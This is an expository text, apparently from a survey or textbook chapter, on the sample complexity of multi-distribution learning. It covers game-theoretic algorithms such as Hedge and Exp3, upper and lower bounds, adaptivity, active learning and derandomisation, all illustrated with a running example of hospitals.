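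The adversary has to know how the learner's mixture performs at each hospital, and a patient from one hospital gives no information about performance at the others. The game takes at least about ln|H|/ε² steps, so drawing one patient from each of the k hospitals at every step would require about k·ln|H|/ε² patients in total. Zhang and colleagues give the same figure for a learner that draws an equal, full-sized sample from every distribution, without any game.

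Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this with Exp3, short for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation. Exp3 is an algorithm for bandit problems, which are named for a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. It runs Hedge on estimated costs. The adversary takes a step as follows.

1. Draw a hospital i with probability q(i), and one patient from it.
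2. Compute the adversary's cost, which is the share of the learner's mixture that classifies the patient correctly.
3. Divide this cost by q(i) to get the estimate for hospital i, and set the estimates for all other hospitals to zero.
4. Update all the weights with Hedge.

The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes dividing by q(i) as a simple trick that makes the estimates unbiased for every option, including those the player did not choose. For example, if a hundred hospitals have equal weight and the true cost at one of them is 1, the estimate for that hospital is 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1.

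These estimates fluctuate widely, which raises the regret. The term ηT/2 in the Hedge bound comes from squared costs. The estimate for hospital i is at most 1/q(i), it is nonzero with probability q(i), and its square enters the bound with weight q(i). Each hospital therefore contributes at most q(i)·q(i)/q(i)² = 1 on average, and all k hospitals together contribute at most k. The term becomes ηkT/2, and the best choice of η gives a regret of √(2Tk·ln k). This is √k times the regret of Hedge when all k costs are observed. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) attributes this factor to observing one entry instead of the full column.

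This bound holds only in expectation. *Explore no more* (2015) explains that plain Exp3 cannot guarantee low regret with high probability because its estimates fluctuate too much, and shows that adding a small constant to the denominator q(i) fixes this. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) emphasises that the adversary's past choices influence which predictors the learner uses later, so the losses are not fixed in advance. Suitable versions of Exp3 cover this case too. With failure probability δ, the logarithm in the regret becomes ln(k/δ).

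### Why the two costs add

Leaving out constants, the learner's regret per step is √(ln|H|/T) and the adversary's is √(k·ln(k/δ)/T). The final error exceeds OPT by at most the sum of the two. The learner's part falls below ε/2 once T is of order ln|H|/ε², and the adversary's once T is of order k·ln(k/δ)/ε². Both parts are small when T is at least the larger of these numbers, and the larger is at most their sum. Since each step uses two patients, one per player, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain a total of order

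(ln|H| + k·ln(k/δ))/ε².

The same T steps serve both players, which is why k does not multiply ln|H|.

A single patient gives very little information about an error rate, but one patient per step is enough because the sampling noise largely cancels over T steps. The learner fixes its mixture before the algorithm draws the patient, so the noise is independent of the mixture and is as likely to lower its estimated loss as to raise it. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that using these estimates instead of the true losses raises the bound on a player's regret by only a constant factor, apart from a term for the failure probability.

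The voting algorithms for the realizable case can also be described as a game in which the hospital weights are the adversary's Hedge weights. But their learner fits a nearly optimal predictor to the weighted mixture in every round. In the published version of their paper, Haghtalab and colleagues point out that this nests one error inside the other, so the number of samples per round is multiplied by the number of rounds. In the agnostic case, finding a nearly optimal predictor takes about ln|H|/ε² samples and the adversary's Hedge needs about ln k/ε² rounds, so the product contains 1/ε⁴.

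Suppose the class in the running example can label 1,000 kinds of case in every possible way. It then has 2^1000 members, so ln|H| is about 693. With k = 100 and δ = 0.01, the term k·ln(k/δ) is about 921, so ensuring that the predictor works at all 100 hospitals takes more samples than choosing from a class of this size. Dividing the sum of the two terms by ε² gives about 646,000 samples, constants aside, compared with about 28 million for equal, full-sized samples from every hospital.

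These savings require many rounds of adaptive sampling. The algorithm updates its weights after every step, so the hospitals would have to supply patients a pair at a time, over hundreds of thousands of rounds. According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, the number of rounds is of the same order as the number of samples. The theorem also bounds only the number of samples, not the running time, and in this example the computation is infeasible because Hedge would have to keep 2^1000 weights.

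In the version of the paper published in 2022, the adversary drew one patient from each hospital and reused this batch for k steps. Haghtalab and colleagues later acknowledged that a lemma was missing a term, which the 2023 paper on stochastic approximation had helped to identify, and that this method needed more samples than they had stated. They restored the original bound by replacing batch reuse with the bandit algorithm.

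### What each term pays for

Haghtalab and colleagues also give a lower bound. For some class of 2^d predictors and some k distributions, every learner needs at least on the order of

(d + k·ln(min(d, k)/δ))/ε²

samples, even if it samples adaptively and outputs a randomised predictor. Two simple problems show where the terms come from, with ε = 0.05 as before.

A single hospital with 1,000 equally common kinds of case shows where the d term comes from. For each kind, either 60% or 40% of the patients are ill, and the class contains every way of labelling the kinds. The best predictor chooses the more common label for each kind and has an error of 0.4. A wrong choice raises the error on that kind from 0.4 to 0.6, so an overall error of 0.45 allows wrong choices on a quarter of the kinds. The learner must be right about most of them, and telling a rate of 60% from one of 40% takes on the order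 of 1/ε² patients of that kind, so the total is of order d/ε². If the hundred hospitals are all copies of this one, the learner still needs that many samples.

For the k term, suppose each of the hundred hospitals sees a single kind of case, found nowhere else. The best predictor again has an error of 0.4 everywhere, so the learner must have an error of at most 0.45 at every hospital. A wrong label gives an error of 0.6 and a coin toss gives 0.5, so the learner must favour the correct label at all hundred. As in the realizable lower bound, the chance of a mistake at each hospital must be near δ/k. Making mistakes that rare now takes about ln(k/δ)/ε² patients per hospital, or k·ln(k/δ)/ε² in total.

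The logarithm appears only in the second problem because the learner can be wrong about many kinds of case within a hospital but must succeed at every hospital. The d term comes from learning a predictor that is mostly right, and the k term comes from making sure that it is good enough at every hospital. The labels in this example are close to coin tosses, but Hanashiro and colleagues find that a k/ε² term can remain when the noise is only moderate. They attribute it to the need to certify that a predictor is near-optimal on each distribution.

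The second problem requires k ≤ d because it needs at least as many kinds of case as hospitals. If k > d, some hospitals must share kinds, and there are only d separate labels to get right, which is why the logarithm contains a minimum. When k ≤ d, the lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant factor, since ln|H| is proportional to d for a class of 2^d predictors.

This also settles, for finite classes, the doubt about the product d·ln k in the lower bound by Chen, Zhang and Zhou. Haghtalab and colleagues show that, for fixed ε and δ, about ln|H| + k·ln k samples are enough, which is fewer than a lower bound of d·ln k would allow when d is much larger than k. They traced the contradiction to a small error in the earlier proof and confirmed the error with Chen, Zhang and Zhou.

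For infinite classes, ln|H| is infinite and the bound for Hedge is useless, even for intervals on a line, whose VC dimension is only 2. Whether the product reappears for infinite classes is therefore a separate question.

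## Classes of finite VC dimension and the closing of the gap

The bound for finite classes contains ln|H|, so a natural way to extend it to an infinite class is to replace that class with a finite one. An infinite class of VC dimension d behaves much like a finite class on any given sample because, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it can label n ≥ d points in at most (en/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.72. For example, 20,000 patients have 2^20,000 possible labellings, but a class with d = 1,000 can produce at most about 54^1,000 of them. The natural logarithm of this limit is about 4,000, compared with 13,900 for all the labellings.

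### The cost of a cover

The learner can therefore draw n patients, list the labellings that H produces on them, and keep one predictor for each labelling, which gives a finite set called a cover. For a single hospital, a sample of order d/ε, times a logarithmic factor, is enough to ensure that every predictor in H disagrees with some predictor in the cover on at most a fraction ε of the patients. As in the realizable case, the learner only has to detect disagreements, and here it can do so without the patients' labels.

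However, the near-twins are only guaranteed at the hospital that supplied the sample. The adversary may put its weight on any hospital, so the learner needs d/ε patients from each, or dk/ε = 2 million in the running example. Awasthi and colleagues point out that the obstacle is the number of samples needed to build the cover and not the size of the cover. Even on all 2 million patients together, the logarithm of the number of labellings is at most about 8,600. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao ran their finite-class algorithm on such a cover, which gives a total of

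(d + k)/ε² + dk/ε,

or 2.4 million. The cover accounts for most of this unless ε is below about 0.011.

The learner can also skip the cover and run ERM on the adversary's current mixture in every round, because uniform convergence holds for infinite classes too. Awasthi and colleagues analysed this method, which draws about d/ε² new patients in each of about ln k/ε² rounds, for a total of d/ε⁴ + k/ε². In the running example that is 160 million patients, four times as many as learning each hospital separately. The number falls when OPT is small, because an error of (1 + α)·OPT + ε takes only about d/(α²ε²) samples. If OPT is 0.2, α = 0.25 adds 0.05 to the error and reduces the total to about 6.4 million.

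At the 2023 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Awasthi and colleagues posed several open problems about this gap. The main one was whether (d·ln k + k·ln(k/δ))/ε² samples are enough for every class of VC dimension d.

### What stood in the way

Awasthi and colleagues could already achieve this rate, up to further logarithms, in the personalised case. Their method is a form of the halving algorithm that replaces Markov's inequality with a restricted game. The adversary may give no hospital more than twice an equal share, which is 2% for a hundred hospitals. An event that affects a fraction ε of patients in the equal mixture therefore affects at most a fraction 2ε in any mixture the adversary can choose. This means a single cover built from the equal mixture works for all these mixtures, and it requires d/ε patients instead of dk/ε.

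The game produces a randomised predictor with an error of at most OPT + ε on every permitted mixture. Its error can then exceed OPT + ε at fewer than 50 hospitals, because otherwise the adversary could put 2% of the weight on each of 50 such hospitals and exceed the bound. The better half of the hospitals keep the predictor, and the halving continues with the rest. The centralised problem is harder because the learner has to combine these predictors into one, and each may be good at different hospitals.

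There was also an obstacle in the theory of regret. The equilibrium argument works if the learner has low regret on the sequence of hospitals that the adversary picks. Awasthi and colleagues considered an oblivious adversary, which fixes a sequence of mixtures in advance and does not react to the learner. The learner draws N samples in total, and its predictor at each step may use data only from the distributions that have appeared so far. They state that some sequence with only k distinct distributions forces a regret per step of order

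√(dk/N).

Reducing this to ε takes dk/ε² samples, which is again 40 million.

This can happen even with cutoffs on a blood value, which have VC dimension 1. Suppose each predictor calls a patient ill if the value is above some cutoff between 0 and 1. All patients at the first hospital have the value 1/2, and a coin toss decides whether slightly more or slightly less than half of them are ill. If most are ill, the best cutoff is below 1/2 and all patients at the second hospital have the value 1/4; otherwise they have the value 3/4. Each further hospital splits the remaining interval in the same way. A single cutoff gives the more common label at every hospital, but the data from earlier hospitals do not help with the next one, which takes another 1/ε² patients. With d different blood tests, each with its own cutoff, the VC dimension is d and the total becomes dk/ε².

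A learner that could visit the hundredth hospital first would do much better, because the value of its patients reveals all the earlier coin tosses. In multi-distribution learning, the learner may sample any hospital at any time, and the adversary is part of the learner's own algorithm. Awasthi and colleagues concluded that a proof would have to examine how this particular adversary behaves, whereas proofs of this kind usually bound each player's regret separately.

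They also considered a standard way of turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one, by running it on every possible labelling of the data and keeping the best result. In this problem the labels influence which hospital the learner samples next, so each labelling would lead to different data.

### Reusing the same patients

Zhang and colleagues solved the main problem in December 2023. In their algorithm, the adversary runs Hedge on the hospitals, starting from equal weights, and the learner responds with ERM. The learner keeps a growing data set whose size depends on a parameter M of order (d + k)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Each round has four steps.

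1. The learner compares every hospital's weight with the highest weight it has on record for that hospital. If any weight has reached twice its recorded value, the learner updates the records and draws more patients, so that each hospital has supplied M times its recorded weight.
2. It finds the predictor in H with the lowest error on the whole data set, weighting the hospitals as the adversary currently does.
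3. It tests this predictor on a small new batch from every hospital. The batch size is k times the hospital's highest weight so far, rounded up.
4. The adversary multiplies each hospital's weight by e^(η·error), so the weight moves towards hospitals where the predictor did badly.

After about ln(k/δ)/ε² rounds, the learner outputs an even mixture of the predictors from all rounds.

Step 2 saves samples by reusing the old patients instead of drawing d/ε² new ones. Reusing data is normally risky because the current weights depend on earlier predictors, which depend on the same patients, so the sample is no longer independent of the errors the learner wants to estimate. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by making the data set large enough to give accurate error estimates for every predictor and every set of weights at once.

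If hospital i has weight wᵢ and has supplied nᵢ patients, the variance of the weighted error estimate is at most Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ. When each nᵢ is at least M·wᵢ, this is at most 1/M, as it would be if the learner had drawn M new patients from the mixture. The probability that one estimate is off by more than ε is then roughly e^(−ε²M/2). Leaving logarithmic factors out of the exponents, the class has about e^d different predictors on a sample, and there are about e^k relevant combinations of weights and sample sizes, so about e^(d+k) estimates could go wrong. The required M grows with the logarithm of this number, so it has to be of order (d + k)/ε².

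### Why the adversary cannot visit every hospital

The data set ends up with about M·S patients, where

S = Σᵢ maxₜ wᵢ(t)

is the sum of the highest weights that the hospitals ever reach. The weights add up to 1 in every round, but their peaks can add up to much more. If the adversary put all its weight on each of a hundred hospitals in turn, S would be 100 and the learner would need 44 million patients. The number of patients for the tests in step 3 grows with S as well. The main part of the proof by Zhang and colleagues therefore shows that S is at most a power of a logarithm.

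Their argument is that hospitals cannot take turns quickly, because the learner's responses slow the changes in the hospitals' weights. The limit on Hedge's updates would not be enough by itself. Hedge changes a weight by a factor of at most about e^η per round, with η of order ε, so a weight could double in about 1/ε rounds, which leaves time for many turns in a run of ln k/ε² rounds.

Suppose that the weights form the hardest possible mixture, on which no predictor in H has an error below some value v. In every later round, the learner finds a predictor whose error on the new mixture is at most about v, since no mixture is harder. On the old mixture, that predictor's error is at least v. Hedge moves weight towards higher errors, so it does not move the weights steadily away from the old mixture. Zhang and colleagues find that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixtures, a standard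 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, grows by at most order η² per round. A hospital's weight therefore takes about 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight hospitals can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time, so only about 8·ln k hospitals can go through this rise during the whole run.

A climb can be faster if it starts from a mixture that is easier than the hardest one. Hedge's low regret limits this effect too, because it bounds how far, in total, the mixtures can fall short of the hardest one in difficulty over the run.

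The argument above is too loose for small weights. It limits the number of hospitals whose weights peak near p to about 1/p², which would add 1/p to S. But if the weights of m such hospitals rise together, their combined weight is about mp, and doubling it takes m times as many rounds as doubling the weight of one hospital. Counting them as a group lowers the limit to about 1/p hospitals, which add only about 1 to S. If each size of p is half the previous one, there are about log₂ k sizes to consider, so S remains logarithmic. The hardest case is when the rises overlap only partly. Zhang and colleagues handle it by selecting disjoint stretches of time that still account for a sizeable fraction of the hospitals.

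Zhang and colleagues' final bound on S is of order log⁸(k/(δε)). This settles how the sample size grows, but the bound is too large to be useful for a hundred hospitals. With δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 12 and its eighth power is about 500 million, but S can never exceed k, which is 100. Constants aside, the bound improves on k only when there are trillions of hospitals. The other constants are also large, and with the values they specify, M alone is about 3·10¹⁴ in the running example. The true value of S may be far smaller than this bound.

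### Narrowing the range of the losses

Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently found a different solution at about the same time. Peng starts from the method that draws new data for ERM in every round and reduces the number of rounds.

Hedge's regret per step is proportional to the width of the losses, the difference between the largest and smallest loss in a round. If the errors at all hospitals lie within √ε of OPT, about ln k/ε rounds are enough instead of ln k/ε². To keep the errors from being too high, Peng runs the original algorithm inside each round with the coarser target √ε. This takes about (d + k)/(√ε)⁴ = (d + k)/ε² samples and gives a predictor with error at most OPT + √ε at every hospital. Peng then raises any error below OPT − √ε to that level.

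However, raising the low errors can make the adversary overestimate a predictor's average error. Suppose ε = 0.01 and OPT = 0.5, and a predictor has an error of 0 at hospitals with 20% of the weight and 0.6 at the rest. Its average error is 0.48, but raising the zeros to 0.4 makes the average appear to be 0.56.

Peng therefore filters the class before the coarse run. The filter removes every predictor whose error is noticeably above OPT on some group of hospitals that holds at least half of the weight. It removes the predictor in the example, which errs 60% of the time on such a group, and keeps the best predictor, whose error is at most OPT at every hospital. For the remaining predictors, raising the low errors to the floor is harmless. If fewer than half of the hospitals by weight have errors below the floor, the worse half has an average error of at most about OPT, and the other half's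 average is no higher even after its low errors are raised. If at least half are below the floor, their errors are low enough to balance the others, which are at most √ε above OPT.

This reduces the total from about (d + k)/ε⁴ to (d + k)/ε³. Using the improved algorithm for the coarse run reduces it again, and after r levels the exponent of 1/ε is 2 + 2/r, which is 4, 3, 8/3 and 5/2 for the first four levels. But each level also multiplies the total by (log k)², which is about 21 for a hundred hospitals. At ε = 0.05, going from one level to two saves only a factor of 20, so the recursion doesn't help. It does help for smaller ε, and with the best choice of r the total is (d + k)/ε² times (k/ε)^o(1), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of k/ε. The method also needs an estimate of OPT, which Peng obtains by trying a grid of values and refining it.

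The two solutions require very different amounts of computation. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues accesses the class only by calling ERM once per round, which comes to about 1,800 calls in the running example, ignoring constants. Their result also answered another of the COLT problems, which asked how many samples such algorithms need. Peng's filter, as written, goes through every subset of the hospitals for every predictor in a cover. A hundred hospitals have about 10³⁰ subsets, and the size of the cover can be exponential in d.

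| Method (agnostic case) | Samples, without constants and logarithms | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max ERM with equal samples | dk/ε² | 40 million |
| Finite-class algorithm on a cover | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 2.4 million |
| ERM on new data in every round (Awasthi and colleagues) | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 160 million |
| Recursive width reduction (Peng) | (d + k)/ε² · (k/ε)^o(1) | 440,000 times a slowly growing factor |
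| Hedge with reused samples (Zhang and colleagues) | (d + k)/ε² | 440,000 |
| Personalised predictors (Awasthi and colleagues) | (d + k)/ε² | 440,000 |
| Lower bound | (d + k)/ε² | 440,000 |

All the additive rates for a single shared predictor rely on a randomised output. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner that must output a single member of H may need about dk/ε² samples.

### What d measures and what can replace it

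In all these bounds, d stands for the logarithm of the number of predictors that the learner can tell apart on a sample. A class of VC dimension d has at least 2^d members, so ln|H| is at least d ln 2, but it can be much larger than d or infinite.

The Littlestone dimension lies between the two. It is defined by a game in which an adversary presents one patient at a time, the learner predicts the label, and the adversary then announces the true one. All the labels announced so far must fit some predictor in H. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on any learner. With cutoffs, the adversary can always present the midpoint of the remaining interval and declare the prediction wrong, so the dimension is infinite although the VC dimension is 1. With only a million possible cutoffs, it is about 20, because each mistake halves the set of remaining cutoffs.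 According to Awasthi and colleagues, the rate for finite classes also holds for classes of finite Littlestone dimension, with that dimension replacing ln|H|.

For predictors that output a score or a probability, VC dimension does not apply directly. Zhang and colleagues extend their algorithm to such predictors with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. For a sample z₁, …, zₙ and independent random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, it is

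Radₙ = E[ maxₕ (1/n)·Σⱼ σⱼ·loss(h, zⱼ) ].

Rademacher complexity is high for a class that can match any pattern of signs, and it usually falls as n grows. The smallest n for which it is at most a small constant times ε replaces the term d/ε² in the sample size. For a class of VC dimension d, the complexity is at most about √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, so the replacement term is again about d/ε². Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the patients who actually occur, so it can be much lower than the worst case. But the learner has to know a bound on it that holds for every mixture of the hospitals, and Zhang and colleagues show that a separate bound for each hospital is not enough.

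The result also covers several loss functions at once, such as one that penalises missed illness more heavily and one that penalises false alarms more heavily. The predictor must do well on the worst combination of hospital and loss. With R loss functions, the sample size grows only by powers of log R.

### How many rounds the agnostic case takes

A direct implementation of the algorithm by Zhang and colleagues would return to the hospitals about ln k/ε² times. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao modify it so that the number of rounds of data collection grows at most logarithmically with 1/ε. Each time their learner collects data, it collects enough to support weights somewhat higher than any so far, for instance twice as high. It can then reuse these data until the weights exceed that level.

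In the simpler version, the algorithm collects data again as soon as any hospital's weight exceeds its allowance. A hospital can cause this only about log₂ k times, because its highest weight so far must roughly double each time and can only rise from 1/k to 1. The number of rounds is therefore at most about k·log₂ k, or 660 for a hundred hospitals. The other version uses the variance Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ, so a hospital may exceed its allowance if others are well below theirs. This reduces the number of rounds to about √k, or 10 for a hundred hospitals. However, the proof uses the log⁸ bound on S, so 660 is the more reliable figure for so few hospitals.

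In the realizable case log k rounds are enough, but Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao give evidence that agnostic learners of this type need far more. They define f(w) as the smallest error that any predictor in H can achieve on the mixture with weights w, so finding the hardest mixture means maximising f. They study this as an abstract problem in which the algorithm can compute f and the direction in which f increases only at weights that its current data support.

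The lower bound uses hard functions that each contain a hidden list of critical hospitals. Until an algorithm has put enough weight on the first few hospitals in the list, f gives no information about the later ones, so the algorithm discovers them roughly one per round. Guessing many at once would take too many samples. When ε is at most of order 1/k and the sample size is near-optimal, the number of rounds must be at least about k^(1/4), even with the variance rule. For exponentially small ε it must be about √k, which matches the number of rounds in the upper bound.

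These lower bounds do not directly apply to multi-distribution learning, because a real learner sees individual patients and can use them for more than running ERM and measuring errors. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao mention Peng's algorithm as a possible way around the obstacle because it uses the data to construct a smaller class, though it currently takes many rounds. They leave open whether an agnostic learner can achieve the near-optimal sample size in a number of rounds polynomial in log(k/ε).

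### Paying only for labels

Scans are often plentiful, but having a specialist diagnose each one is expensive. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, study a learner with access to unlimited unlabelled scans and count only the labels it requests.

They first improve the bound for ordinary, passive learning to (d + k)(OPT + ε)/ε², up to logarithms. This formula gives the realizable rate when OPT is 0 and the agnostic rate when OPT is bounded away from 0. In the running example, the bound is 154,000 samples if OPT is 0.3, 26,400 if it is 0.01 and 22,000 if it is 0.

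Their active learner runs a passive multi-distribution learner with a coarse target, discards predictors that are clearly bad, and repeats this with a finer target. It requests labels only for patients on whom the remaining predictors disagree. The saving depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which is the probability of finding such a patient among predictors within distance r of the best one, divided by r, at its largest over the relevant r. For cutoffs and evenly spread blood values, the predictors within distance r of the best differ only in a band of probability 2r, so θ is 2. If θ is the largest coefficient at any hospital, the number of labels in the realizable case is about

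θ·(d + k)·ln(1/ε).

Zhang and Zhou prove that this is optimal in general. With θ = 2 it comes to about 6,600 labels in the running example, compared with 22,000 for a passive learner.

When OPT is larger than about ε, the bound has further terms, including k·OPT/ε², which has no counterpart for a single distribution. With one hospital, the learner can ignore patients on whom all remaining predictors agree, because those predictors all make the same errors there. With several hospitals, those errors affect which hospital is the worst, so the learner has to measure them. If OPT is 0.3, this takes about 120 labels per hospital, or 12,000 in total. Zhang and Zhou show that a learner that must output a member of H cannot avoid this term.

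### Is the product d·log k necessary?

The upper bounds for infinite classes multiply d by logarithms of k, while the best lower bound contains d without them. Awasthi and colleagues posed the problem of whether this extra factor is necessary, which the results for the realizable case also left open. Ignoring other logarithms and constants, (d + k·ln k)/ε² is about 580,000 in the running example, and (d·ln k + k·ln k)/ε² is about 2 million.

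The result for finite classes restricts which classes could prove the larger bound. Since (ln|H| + k·ln k)/ε² samples are enough for a finite class, a class that needs d·ln k/ε² samples when d is much larger than k must have roughly k^d members or more, far above the minimum of 2^d for VC dimension d. For the same reason, its Littlestone dimension must be at least of order d·ln k.

Awasthi and colleagues connect the problem with compression schemes. Such a scheme keeps a few examples from a correctly labelled data set and reconstructs all the other labels from them. For cutoffs, the scheme only needs to keep the healthy patient with the highest value and the ill patient with the lowest. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986, and a central question is whether every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps only on the order of d examples. Awasthi and colleagues suggest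 that the logarithm may be absent for classes of finite Littlestone dimension because these have stronger compression guarantees. In their view, a lower bound of order d·ln k + k would be evidence that schemes of size d do not always exist, though they do not state a formal implication.

In the August 2025 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues list the exact dependence on logarithms as a question for further study.

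## Randomised predictors and a single deployed predictor

All the agnostic learners with additive sample sizes output a random mixture of predictors and draw one of them afresh for each patient. A hospital that installs a diagnostic program usually wants the same scan to get the same answer every time. A learner could promise any of three things:

- a random mixture F of predictors whose expected error is at most OPT + ε at every hospital,
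- one fixed predictor, of any form, whose error is at most OPT + ε at every hospital,
- one fixed member of the class H whose error is at most OPT + ε at every hospital.

The list runs from the weakest guarantee to the strongest. The mixture's expected error is averaged over its predictors separately at each hospital, so it can be low everywhere even if every predictor fails at some hospital, as long as they fail at different ones. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an extreme example. Each of k hospitals sees a single kind of case, found nowhere else, and each of k predictors is wrong only about the cases at a different hospital. An even mixture of these predictors has an expected error of 1/k at every hospital, yet each predictor is wrong about every patient at one hospital.

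Suppose there are 100 hospitals and the class also contains a predictor that is always right, so OPT is 0. A learner with ε = 0.05 may output the uniform mixture of the other hundred predictors, because its expected error is 0.01 at every hospital. If the hospitals then draw one predictor from this mixture and all install it, one hospital will get only wrong answers. Markov's inequality guarantees only that, with probability at least 1/2, a single draw has error at most 2k(OPT + ε) at every hospital. Here that bound is 10, which is useless because an error rate is never more than 1.

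A majority vote would solve this example, since 99 of the 100 predictors are right about each case. Voting failed for the two hospitals whose criteria disagreed on 60% of the same scans, but a fixed predictor can still do as well as the mixture by following hospital A's criteria on half of the disputed scans and hospital B's on the other half, which gives an error of 0.3 at both. This predictor need not belong to H, and finding one like it may take more data or computation than finding the mixture.

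### Finding one good member of the class

The lower bound of order dk/ε² by Zhang and colleagues applies to proper learners, which must output a member of H. Their proof uses a class of 2^d predictors in which only one, h*, is an acceptable output. The others are split into k equal groups. A predictor in group i does exactly as well as h* at every hospital except hospital i, where its average loss is 8ε higher. Each patient acts as a separate, nearly fair coin toss for each predictor, so one predictor's results give no information about another's.

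To return h*, the learner has to rule out group i, and only data from hospital i can help it do so. The group has about 2^d/k members, and with too few patients, some members will look at least as good as h* by luck. Preventing this takes on the order of ln(2^d/k)/ε² patients from hospital i, which is about d/ε² unless k is enormous. Every hospital has such a group, so the total is of order dk/ε².

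Min-max ERM achieves this rate. In the running example, that is 40 million samples, compared with 440,000 for a mixture. The theorem assumes that ε is below 0.01 and d is at least 2·log(8k), and the constant in its bound is 1/240,000.

A mixture avoids the search for h*. If the learner draws uniformly from the whole class, without looking at any data, it picks a member of group i with probability about 1/k. The expected excess loss at hospital i is then about 8ε/k, which is at most ε for eight or more hospitals. So the learner needs samples in this example only because it must single out one member that is good everywhere. The theorem does not settle how many samples a learner would need if it could deploy a fixed predictor outside H. In this construction, a predictor outside H that always gives the same answer has the lowest possible loss at every hospital.

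### Why derandomising is computationally hard

When two hospitals dispute the same scans, any even split of those scans works. With many hospitals, each sees its own selection of scans, and the split has to be even within every selection. Larsen and colleagues show that finding such a split can be computationally hard, by a reduction from discrepancy minimisation.

The input to that problem is an n × n table of zeros and ones. The task is to label each column +1 or −1 so that, in each row, the labels of the columns marked 1 sum to as near zero as possible. Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved in 2011 that two types of table are NP-hard to tell apart. In the first type, some labelling makes every row's sum zero. In the second, every labelling leaves some row with a sum of at least c√n in absolute value, where c is a constant.

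Larsen and colleagues turn such a table into a learning problem.

1. Take n kinds of case that the class can label in every possible way, one for each column.
2. Create two hospitals for each row. Both see the kinds of case marked 1 in that row, all equally often. At one hospital all these patients are ill, and at the other all are healthy.
3. Run the deterministic learner on the 2n hospitals and compute the worst error of its predictor.

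If the predictor labels a share q of a row's cases ill, its error rates at the two hospitals are 1 − q and q. The larger is 1/2 when the split is even and more than 1/2 otherwise. With three kinds of case and three rows that each mark a different pair, no labelling splits every row evenly, because two of the three kinds must get the same label. The predictor is then always wrong at one of the two hospitals that see that pair.

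If the table has a balanced labelling, some member of the class has error 1/2 at every hospital, so OPT is 1/2 and the learner must find a predictor with error at most 1/2 + ε. If the table is of the other type, every fixed predictor has error at least 1/2 + c/(2√n) at some hospital. When n is small enough that c/(2√n) exceeds ε, the worst error of the learner's predictor shows which type the table is. A fast deterministic learner would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. A randomised predictor can toss a coin for each patient, which gives an expected error of 1/2 at every hospital for any table.

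The learner in this argument may know all the distributions exactly, since the table describes them completely, and ERM may also be easy. The hard part is deciding how to label the cases. By the theorem, if no fast randomised algorithm solves NP-hard problems, then either training the predictor or using it must take more than polynomial time. Under that assumption, there is no general polynomial-time way to combine ERM predictors into a fixed one, including by majority vote.

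The result is asymptotic, applying as d, k and 1/ε all become large. The construction needs two hospitals per row, so a hundred hospitals allow at most 50 kinds of case. A large computer could try all 2^50 labellings. The difficulty also decreases as OPT approaches 0. Larsen and colleagues lower OPT by adding a trivial case to every hospital, but this limits n to about (OPT/ε)². When OPT is close to ε, only a constant number of cases remain, which is consistent with efficient voting working in the realizable setting.

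### Rounding each input separately

The hardness proof relies on hospitals that give opposite labels to the same image. Larsen and colleagues show that derandomising becomes easy if the distributions are label-consistent, meaning that a given image has the same probability of label 1 at every hospital. The distribution of images may still differ greatly between hospitals, and the class need not contain a good predictor.

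Their algorithm first learns a mixture F and then rounds it. For each image, it draws one predictor from F and permanently assigns that predictor's label to the image. The average error over these draws equals the mixture's at each hospital. If a hospital sees 10,000 images equally often, each draw can change its error by at most 0.0001, and most of the changes cancel, so the hospital's error typically differs from the mixture's by at most 0.005. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities, implies that the chance of a deviation above ε/2 = 0.025 at one or more of a hundred such hospitals is less than one in a thousand.

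Frequent images need separate treatment. Suppose a single image accounts for 30% of a hospital's cases, always with the same label, and the mixture gets it right nine times out of ten. The image contributes 0.03 to the mixture's expected error, but after rounding the mixture to a single deterministic predictor, it contributes either 0 or 0.3.

The algorithm therefore draws an additional sample from every hospital and looks for images that appear repeatedly with a clear majority label. For these it uses the majority label instead of F. Let pᵢ(x) be the share of image x among the cases at hospital i, and let β(x) be the difference between its probability of label 1 and 1/2. The algorithm has to catch every image for which

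β(x)²·pᵢ(x) > ε²/(8·ln(4k/δ))

at some hospital. In the running example with δ = 0.01, an image that always has the same label passes this threshold if it makes up more than about one case in 8,500. If 60% of its labels are 1, it has to make up about one case in 340. An image whose labels are evenly split never passes, because either answer is wrong equally often.

This step uses label consistency, which makes the majority label at one hospital the best answer at every other hospital, so no mixture can do better on these images. If the hospitals' majority labels differed, using one hospital's label could greatly increase the error at another.

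Ignoring logarithmic factors, the additional sample is of order k/ε², or 40,000 in the running example, which brings the total to 480,000. The full bound also contains the factor ln²(k/(εδ)), which is about 150 here and would raise the 40,000 to about 6 million.

A table with an answer for every possible image would be far too large, so Larsen and colleagues instead use a hash function that assigns each image a fixed number that behaves like a random draw. The predictor outputs 1 if this number is below the share of F that outputs 1 for that image. A random polynomial with about 20 coefficients is a good enough hash function for a hundred hospitals. The theorem requires a finite set of possible inputs, which is a mild restriction for data stored on a computer.

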